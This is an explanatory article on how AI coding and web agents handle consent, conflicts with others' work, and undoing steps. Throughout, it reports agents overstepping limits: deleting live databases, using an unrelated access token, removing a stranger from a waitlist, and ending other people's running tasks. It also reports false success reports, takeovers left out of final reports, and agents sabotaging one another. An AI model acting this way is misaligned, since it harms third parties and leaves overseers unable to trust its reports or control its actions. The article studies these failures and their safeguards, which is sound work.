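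Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about five actions for a novice and 12 for an expert. The agent may choose some of these actions only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

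People also supervise individual steps less often on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight AI communities on Reddit. They drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts, then used a language model to look for types they had missed, and ended up with 23.

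GPT-5.1 then searched all the posts for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts. In a check against human judgements on 95 posts, the model's labels were right about 95% of the time, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures that people had identified. These six types are the most relevant to consent and to discoveries made partway through a task.

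| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, including a plan the user had accepted | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the requested scope | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Failed to adapt its plan when circumstances changed | 0.5% |

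Agents departing from the expected course accounted for 763 reports, and agents failing to adapt accounted for 35. These counts don't establish how common each problem is relative to the other. In SWE-Shift, even the strongest systems lost most of their successes after a midway change.

Failures to adapt are probably underreported because they are harder to see than departures from the plan. A user can spot a departure by comparing the agent's work with the plan, but to spot a failure to adapt, the user has to know that something changed. An agent that sticks to an outdated plan may appear to be doing what it was told. If a customer changes address after the billing agent copies the backup, the manager may learn of the mistake only when a bill goes to the wrong address weeks later, and by then it will look like an ordinary data error.

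Users who do notice the damage may also describe it as something else, such as a wrong result or a false report of success. The classification was based only on their descriptions, and the classifier's instructions excluded complaints that an agent wasn't good enough at a task. But failures to adapt may also be less common in everyday use than in SWE-Shift, because in many coding sessions only the agent's own actions change anything.

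The number of Reddit posts about a kind of failure is a poor guide to how often it happens. Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced the kind of failure described. Their answers had almost no correlation with the number of Reddit reports (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

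Participants also tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show what people miss in practice.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin, this happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

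The only explanation for the deletion comes from the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty, and that it had ignored an instruction not to proceed without approval. The empty results may well have been the unexpected state that set off the deletion. But a model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what caused the behaviour. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but he then restored it.

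Both the customer and the hosting company have given detailed accounts of a second case, from April 2026. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it found mismatched login details. It then used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

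The hosting company, Railway, confirms the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately with no way to undo it. The company's website gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests made by software.

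Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular uses. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

This agent also wrote a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. That fits what happened, but it is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked. Even without the confession, the established facts show what went wrong with the approval. Crane had not asked for anything to be deleted, and the token let the agent do it anyway.

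Monitoring would have helped little, because few people could read a command, understand it and interrupt within nine seconds. A permission prompt might not have worked either. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a user would have had to look it up to learn that it held the live database.

### Why more requests may not help

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. That is reasonable for a few dangerous actions. A broader proposal, that agents ask before most actions, depends on people continuing to read the requests.

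Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

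The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session fits what Salerno and colleagues heard from practitioners, and it matches earlier research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

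A rough calculation shows how asking more often can backfire. Suppose the agent asks only before deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. This produces ten requests in a session and covers 60% of the dangerous actions. If the user catches 17% of those, the requests prevent

$$0.60 \times 0.17 \approx 10\%$$

of the dangerous actions. If the agent asks before every action, the requests cover all the dangerous ones, but a user who has already seen more than 50 prompts catches only 5%. The shorter list is better as long as it covers at least $0.05/0.17$, or about 29%, of the dangerous actions. Neither policy prevents many of them.

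The 60% is made up, and the user might catch more if every request described the consequences plainly.

Some software also uses past approvals to learn which actions to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

### Approving a plan and its limits

People seem to look harder at plans than at single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users are responding to what the plans contain, but the figures don't show that they would catch a dangerous step. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way to ask for a revision.

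The manager could approve a plan for the billing job along with a few limits: no messages outside the firm, no changes to the old system, and no interference with other teams' jobs. The first limit covers the emails, although nobody knew about them on Tuesday. The manager can foresee that the job might send messages outside the firm, and can forbid them without knowing what would cause them. The tests for a material change can suggest other limits, such as one on spending.

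Many users complain that agents depart from accepted plans, so such limits can't rely on the agent's cooperation alone. The billing agent could use a login that can't write to the old system, and the firm could block outgoing mail from the new system until the manager allows it. Replit responded to the deletion similarly, by separating development databases from live ones. Railway's 48-hour delay helps even when both the agent and the user have made a mistake.

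An agent can also break a limit without realising it. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files. The account rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so it is much less certain than the other two. If it is accurate, the instruction was clear, but the agent didn't recognise that it applied. A login without access to the originals would have protected them.

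Users may also find it hard to write good limits. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking users about each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions while the agent was working. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action when it came up. Ready-made limits for common jobs might work better than asking every user to write their own.

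Another option is to have a second model check each action. In Anthropic's test, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The test didn't measure how many harmless commands the check would also block, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An action can also pass the check without the user's consent. If the check classified the import as safe and let it run, the manager still wouldn't have agreed to the emails.

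Mittal and colleagues suggest previewing the whole job before it starts, then telling the user during the work if the agreed terms need to change. A preview of the billing job might have revealed the emails on Tuesday if it had included the import tool's settings. Otherwise, the agent could do hundreds of routine steps without prompting the user and send one message on Thursday: "You said no messages outside the firm, but this import will email 2,000 customers."

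## Conflicts with other people's work

The export job that blocked the billing agent on Wednesday evening belongs to the accounts team. If the office manager has no say in that team's work, the agent is asking the wrong person, however well it describes the consequences.

An agent often can't tell whose work it is dealing with. A database may show which login is holding a table, but several people may share that login, and nothing shows whether anyone is waiting for the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The article also gives the example of an agent that honestly mistakes a branch of shared code for its own.

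The person harmed usually isn't part of the conversation with the agent. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported on an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software never checked who owned the booking. According to Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026), the man had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it. His approval wouldn't have made the removal acceptable, because he had no right to give up the stranger's place.

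### Side effects and the people who bear them

The example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

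One proposed remedy is to penalise change. The simplest penalty is the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the present state and the starting state. It would give the billing agent a reason to stop the export from finishing, since a finished export is also a change. A better penalty compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The export would have finished without the agent, so the penalty applies only if the agent ends it. But "doing nothing" can be hard to define, for example for a robot already carrying something heavy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment with a pushable box, and focused particularly on side effects that an agent can't reverse.

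The size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. Deleting an empty lock file barely changes a disk but can ruin a colleague's work. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a proxy for harm to other people's interests, and noted that an agent need not avoid side effects that everyone likes. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside cellphones, which probably belong to someone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with files. When told to clean up a folder, a cautious agent deletes the obvious trash and asks about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, including the only copy of some live credentials.

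In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) attributed agents' side effects to their models, which inevitably leave out parts of the world. Ignorance is not the whole explanation, because agents sometimes interfere with other people's work even after noticing it.

### A running task in the way

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 268 test cases in which a running task already holds a resource that the agent needs. It tests for destructive resource preemption ("takeover" for short), which means getting the resource by ending, overwriting, evicting or degrading the task that holds it.

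If a resource has capacity $C_R$, the running task uses $C_A$ and the requested task needs $C_B$, they conflict when

$$C_A + C_B > C_R .$$

In one case, a program serving a language model holds most of the memory on the only GPU, leaving about 13 GiB free. The agent has to train another model, which ends up using about 119 GiB. Tasks can also conflict over a resource that only one of them can hold at a time, such as a lock or a network port, for which capacity is not a useful measure.

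The researchers ran every case in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, and kept it only if it passed four checks:

1. The requested task succeeds when the resource is free.
2. The running task is healthy and demonstrably holds the resource.
3. The requested task then fails, stalls or runs too slowly.
4. The requested task succeeds again once the running task releases the resource.

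These checks rule out cases where the requested task was broken. A trial run with an agent then confirmed that the scoring worked and that the agent couldn't see it. GPT-5.6 Sol built the cases and had up to five rounds to repair any that failed. Most of the cases involve computer resources, but 20 come from daily life, such as one involving a meeting room that someone else has booked.

Seventeen models ran in three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), in 30 combinations. A run counted as a takeover if programs found that the requested task had succeeded but the running task was no longer healthy. Separately, Qwen3.8-27B read each log and judged whether the agent had deliberately interfered. The table gives averages for runs with no extra instructions.

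| Kind of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data that an agent can overwrite without an error | A settings file that a live program uses | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lock or reservation | A database write lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Name or place that only one task can use | A network port | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Capacity that tasks can share at lower speed | Processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |
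| Limited pool with too little left | Disk space | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| All cases | | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Interference is usually more common than takeover because some attempts fail. For locks, takeovers are slightly more common, so some must have happened without deliberate interference. The running task can fail even if the agent never targeted it.

Takeover rates ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. At least one agent took over the resource in 203 of the 268 cases. The takeover rate was lower in the daily-life cases, at 26.9%. In one of these, Qwen3.8-Max needed a room for eight people, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it, and reported only that it had booked the client meeting and sent the invitations.

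### What agents did once they knew

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs, compared with 36.1% of the others, so ignorance can't be the main explanation. In AgentAbstain, too, most failures came after the warning had appeared. The gap between 68.5% and 36.1% doesn't mean that noticing a conflict makes an agent more aggressive, since an agent that hasn't noticed the other task is less likely to target it deliberately.

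Agents that told the user about the conflict usually didn't wait for an answer. In 65.6% of the runs that reported the conflict, the agent interfered before the user had decided, and in only 19.4% did it stop and leave the choice to the user. Xie and colleagues also report that 97.9% of the agents that both mentioned the conflict and deliberately interfered acted unilaterally, but this figure adds little because it covers only agents already known to have interfered.

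The researchers then told the agent that the container was shared and that it should avoid affecting existing work. Deliberate interference fell by 6.9 percentage points and takeovers by 5.9. Agents recognised the conflict about as often as before, so the instruction mainly changed how they responded to it. A different instruction, which authorised the agent to stop local processes if necessary, raised interference by 7.7 points. Interference rates under the two instructions therefore differed by only about 15 points.

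*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 ordinary tasks in which a sentence about scope had a much larger effect than the instruction in ClashBench. Removing the statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The tasks didn't require those actions, so an agent could obey the sentence and still finish. In ClashBench, leaving the other task alone often means leaving the requested one unfinished, which is probably why the instruction had less effect.

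The harness also changed individual decisions. When the same model faced the same case in Claude Code and OpenCode, its decision about whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons, although the two harnesses had similar averages. In one case, the model in Claude Code refused to end the running task without authorisation, while in OpenCode it ended the task. Most settings had only one run per case, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

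### How far the rates carry over

Every ClashBench case contains a conflict, so the 44.5% figure doesn't measure how often agents damage other people's work in ordinary use. The sandbox also lacked much of what might restrain an agent in an office. Tools ran without approval prompts, and nobody was available to approve a takeover while the agent worked. An agent could still end its run by explaining the problem, but it may have treated that as failing the task. In a bare container, an agent may also see a running process as something left behind.

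Agents can interfere far less often when ownership is obvious. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and continued them with another model playing the user and the tools. When the agent tried to submit its work, the system rejected its credential, but a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Three models used the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 of the 100 cases. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, had deliberately interfered in 43.2% of its ClashBench runs. Naming the colleague may have lowered the rate, and so may including a simulated user who could reply, but the tasks differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

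ClashBench's running tasks also can't respond to the agent, whereas other agents can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on one server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in.

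### A lock file that may be abandoned

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, creates a file called index.lock while it updates its record of the next set of changes, then removes it. If Git crashes before removing the file, the file blocks later updates until someone deletes it. An agent therefore gets the same error from an abandoned lock as from one that protects a colleague's work. In one ClashBench run, an agent got this error, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted a lock that was in use.

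The agent could have checked several things first.

| Check | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did one of the agent's own commands create the lock? | If so, and that command has ended, the agent can safely remove it | If not, the owner could be anyone with access |
| Is Git running in this folder? | If so, the lock is probably in use | Git may be running on another computer that shares the folder |
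| How old is the lock? | A lock a few seconds old is probably in use | An old one may belong to a colleague who went to lunch with a commit message half written |
| Does it disappear after a few minutes? | If so, the agent can continue | Some operations take longer |

Suppose the agent starts with a 30% belief that the lock is in use. It looks for a Git process, which it would find 80% of the time if the lock were in use and never if it were abandoned. It finds none, so the chance that the lock is in use falls to

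$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\% .$$

If half of all locks in use disappear within ten minutes and this one doesn't, the chance that it is in use falls to about 4%. Searching the same computer again won't lower that chance much further, because another search would miss the same things.

A 4% risk is hard to justify because a colleague would suffer the loss and the agent usually has a harmless alternative. It can make a separate copy of the repository, with its own lock, and work there. This works unless the task has to change the original folder or needs something that isn't in the copy.

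In that case, the agent should leave the lock alone and ask. If only the user works in the folder, the user can decide and probably knows whether an editor is open somewhere. If other people use the folder, the user may be able to name them, but the lock's owner has to say whether the lock is still needed. An administrator with authority over the folder could also decide, provided the agent explains that someone may lose work. If nobody answers, the agent should report the unfinished step and continue with any work that doesn't depend on it.

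The agent can't rely on putting the lock file back later. If two Git processes have changed the same record in the meantime, one may have overwritten the other's changes, and restoring the lock won't recover them. Xie and colleagues found other agents describing disruptive actions as routine or reversible, though they don't estimate how often this happened. An agent that notices a lock may still not know how to recover from it, and almost every system failed on SWE-Shift's changes to locks and similar resources.

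### Takeovers that go unreported

Xie and colleagues also examined the final reports from runs where the agent had deliberately interfered and the takeover had succeeded. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it. They call this "deceptive concealment", but their test measures only omission from the final report. It doesn't assess whether the agent meant to hide anything, and it excludes messages from earlier in the run. For instance, the agent that trained a model on the crowded graphics processor wrote during the run that it was going to stop the other service, but its final report covered the training results and left that out.

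Agents' reports normally leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs from 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled that plan instead of what it did. An agent that planned to train a model, and had to stop someone else's service to do it, might likewise report the training and leave out stopping the service. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their results don't show intent.

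By that standard, agents mention takeovers fairly often, since about two-thirds of the reports acknowledged the conflict or the interference at least vaguely. But stopping a colleague's work matters much more than reading a file, so a good report would always mention it.

The different instructions in ClashBench allow a rough test of whether agents' omissions are deliberate. If agents were hiding misconduct, they should omit it more often when told to protect other work and less often when permitted to stop it. The omission rate was 32.8% with the protective instruction, 32.1% with none and 31.2% with permission. The differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be chance. The instructions also affected which runs ended in a takeover, so the three groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern fits careless summarising better than deliberate concealment.

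Agents also give misleading reports when their actions haven't affected anyone else. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's report claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, but researchers would need evidence to establish that, such as reasoning about what to hide. Anthropic found such reasoning in its experiment with three agents, some of which wrote about disguising their programs from the others.

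The model that judged the reports, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the 17 models tested. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions about concealment by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small could miss an error rate as high as 6%.

Whatever the cause, the accounts team needs to know if the billing agent stopped the team's export, or the team may send out figures from a half-finished file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reports state both what an agent did and what its actions establish. A report on a takeover should also list every process the agent stopped and every file it changed or deleted but hadn't created. The harness could compile much of that list from its own log and send it to the owners it can identify, so they wouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

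## Stopping partway and undoing steps

Suppose the billing agent is merging two accounts that belong to one customer, who owes $300 on the second. It adds the $300 to the first account, then deletes the second. If it stops between these two steps, the books show the debt twice. The firm would be better off if the agent had finished the merge or never begun it. Stopping therefore has consequences of its own, which depend on when the agent stops.

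*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand et al., 2026) checked what agents left behind in 28 Windows tasks, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. After each run, programs compared the result with the changes the task allowed, regardless of what the agent reported. The table gives results for runs with expert-written instructions.

| Agent | Finished correctly | Failed, nothing damaged | Reported success, result wrong | Failed, unwanted changes left |
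|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 never did any damage, but it finished only one task. Each agent tried each task once, so the last two columns cover 24 runs. In 19 of those, the agent reported success, though some of the 19 only returned a wrong value and changed no records. One agent saved a new patient with the wrong insurance number and reported that it was done. In this test, agents that wrongly reported success were a bigger problem than agents that gave up halfway.

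### Four ways to stop

Developers' rules let an agent abandon a task rather than break a safeguard, but the agent still has to decide what to do about the steps it has already taken.

| Choice | What the agent does | In the account merge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the work and intends to resume | Notes that it has moved the debt but not deleted the second account | Someone bills the customer twice in the meantime |
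| Abandon | Ends the work and leaves its completed steps in place | Tells the manager that the debt appears twice | Nobody cleans up |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier state | Resets the first account to its old balance | The reset erases a payment the customer has just made |
| Compensate | Takes a new action that offsets the old one | Enters a $300 credit on the first account | The credit doesn't undo a reminder that has already gone out |

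If the customer pays $50 while the agent is working, resetting the balance loses the payment, but a $300 credit doesn't.

Rolling back an agent is also different from undoing its actions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that a harness can always return a model to an earlier point by cutting off the end of its transcript. The files it changed and the messages it sent stay as they are. An agent restored this way may have no record that it already sent an email, and may send it again.

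### Transactions and sagas

Databases have been able to undo a half-finished merge for decades. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions of which either all take effect or none do. The database logs the old value before each change, and if something fails before the transaction commits, it uses the log to restore those values. If the two steps of the merge form one transaction, stopping between them leaves the accounts as they were.

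Some actions, such as dispensing cash from a cash machine, can't be undone using a log. Gray calls these "real" actions and says they must wait until the transaction commits.

Gray also saw that transactions suit work that takes seconds. A travel agent's booking might take weeks and involve an airline, a hotel and a car rental company, each of which commits its own transaction. If the customer cancels, the travel agent can't reverse the airline's transaction and has to run a new one to cancel the seat.

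Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this practice into a general method. A long transaction holds on to database resources and delays everyone else, so they split it into short ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, and pair them with compensating transactions $C_1, C_2, \dots$. The database then guarantees that one of two things happens:

$$T_1\,T_2 \cdots T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1 \cdots T_j\; C_j \cdots C_1 .$$

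If the flight and hotel bookings succeed but no car is available, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A saga gives up some of a transaction's protection. Other people can see each step as soon as it commits, so an airline may turn someone away because the saga has booked a seat that it later cancels. Compensation can also fail, and it may not reverse every consequence, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes. The agent must also know which steps took effect, which is hard when an operation's real outcome differs from what its response reported, as in some SWE-Shift scenarios. Gray suggested that, as a last resort in such cases, the program send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a person.

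### Why nobody can take back an email

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the third condition. Even if the sender could delete the message from 2,000 inboxes, anyone who had read it could still remember it. The "undo send" button in some email programs works by waiting a few seconds before sending, so it cancels a message that hasn't left yet.

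Sending a correction is a compensating action, and it reaches only some of the people who need it. If 60% of 2,000 customers open each email, and opening one is independent of opening the other, 24% of them, or 480 people, will read the mistaken email and miss the correction. The real number would probably be lower, since people who open one email from a firm are more likely to open the next.

Several recent systems apply Gray's remedy to agents. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) keeps an agent's local changes reversible and holds back its external effects until the software has checked the whole task. This works well for email, because the agent can usually continue without a reply, but less well for a flight booking, where the agent may need the airline's answer before choosing its next step.

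### Cancel first or hold first

Suppose the manager asks an agent to move them to a different flight. The agent could cancel the old ticket and then look for a new seat, or hold a new seat and then cancel the old ticket.

Let $q$ be the chance that the new flight has no seat, $L$ the loss if the manager is stranded, and $h$ the fee for a hold, which the airline charges only if there is a seat. Cancelling first has an expected cost of $qL$. Holding first costs $(1-q)h$, because if there is no seat the manager pays nothing and keeps the old ticket. Holding first is better when

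$$qL > (1-q)h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{h}{L+h} .$$

With a 5% chance of no seat, an $800 loss and a $25 fee, cancelling first costs $40 on average and holding first costs $23.75. The two options cost the same when the chance of no seat is about 3%. If holds are free, the agent should hold first whenever the seat is in any doubt.

Cancelling first can still be the better choice. If the agent has just seen an empty seat, the chance of losing it in the next minute might be one in 200. Cancelling first then costs $4 on average, while the hold costs almost $25. But if the manager is flying to a wedding and would give $20,000 not to miss it, the same risk costs $100 on average, so the hold is better.

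A deadline can also change which step should come first. Suppose arranging the hold creates a 10% chance of missing the deadline for a $300 refund on the old ticket. In the original example, this raises the expected cost of holding first to $0.95 \times (25 + 30) = \$52.25$, so cancelling first becomes better.

### When the crucial fact comes too late

Holding the seat first follows a common rule of doing reversible steps before irreversible ones. Microsoft's guidance for software designers similarly puts irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded. The rule works for the flight because the hold is reversible and reveals whether there is a seat.

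Some facts appear only after an irreversible step, as when a surgeon has to make an incision to complete the diagnosis. Suppose the new billing system has a nonrefundable $200 setup fee, and the firm can find out whether the system will accept its customers' direct debits only after paying it. There is a 20% chance that the system won't accept them, which would end the project. The firm also has to check its doubtful accounts, which takes $400 of staff time and has a 5% chance of showing that the project isn't worth pursuing. This step is reversible because the firm could throw away the corrected records, but it can't recover the staff time.

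Checking the accounts first costs $400 + 0.95 \times 200 = \$590$ on average. Paying the fee first costs $200 + 0.80 \times 400 = \$520$. In general, if the reversible step costs $R$ and ends the project with probability $s$, and the irreversible step costs $K$ and ends it with probability $p$, doing the reversible step first is better only if

$$sK > pR .$$

Here $sK$ is $10 and $pR$ is $80, so the agent should recommend paying the fee first, although the manager still has to approve the payment. If the irreversible step were an email to 2,000 customers, $K$ would be much larger and the usual order would probably be better.

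This calculation works only if someone knows that the irreversible step will reveal something. If nobody suspects that the import sends emails, the agent has no reason to assign that a probability. It can still make the irreversible step smaller by importing only the manager's record first. If that sends an email, only the manager gets it. But a trial can miss effects that appear only in a full run, such as a message the system sends when the last record arrives, and some steps can't be divided.

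Benchmarks rarely test what happens after an irreversible step. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on live shopping, booking and application websites, but blocks the final request before it reaches the site. It also excludes tasks with a chain of irreversible steps along the way. These restrictions protect the websites, but the benchmark can't show how an agent would respond if an airline took the payment and then reported that the flight was full.

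### Predicting what a click will do

To put steps in the right order, an agent has to know which ones are irreversible. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict this for 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Trained annotators gave each action one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Following a link, typing a review without submitting it |
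| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, or effects on other people, money or legal position | Sending an email, posting a review, deleting an account |

The models saw a page and a proposed action and had to predict the label. None of the general-purpose models got much more than 60% right overall. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of the HIGH actions, depending on the group of websites and whether it worked from a screenshot or text. In one of these formats, GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% to 80% of the HIGH actions but labelled at most 22% of LOW actions correctly.

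Models often rated an action by the task it belonged to or by the words on a button. They labelled filling in a field on a passport application as HIGH, although nothing happens until the user submits the form. They also gave that label to clicking a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the data, which raised its accuracy from under 40% to 80%. The trained model caught 90% of HIGH actions on new websites of the kinds in its training data, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data left out. At the 67% rate, it would flag all three HIGH actions in a task only about 30% of the time, if the misses are independent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

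The annotators couldn't always predict an action's effects either. When they weren't sure about an action, they could carry it out and revise the label after seeing the result, but an agent that tries an action to learn its effect has already caused that effect.

How easily an action can be undone can also depend on details its name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with AI help and agreed with only 75, judging most of the other tools harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi also closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor didn't come back in any of them.

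### Undo in practice

On the web, the easiest mistake to undo is going to the wrong page. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called WebRollback. After each action, a model judges the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it can choose any earlier step, and the software reloads the web address saved at that step. The table compares WebRollback with an agent that has only an ordinary back button, using tasks on real websites limited to 16 steps.

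| Model | Mind2Web-Live, without | Mind2Web-Live, with rollback | WebVoyager, without | WebVoyager, with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9% | 24.1% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.5% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 20.8% | 21.7% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 13.4% | 20.8% | 28.8% | 33.8% |

Rollback helped in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 7 percentage points, though some gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The tasks mostly involve finding information, which suits the method because reloading an address returns the agent to a page but doesn't withdraw a submitted form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real actions are much harder or impossible to reverse.

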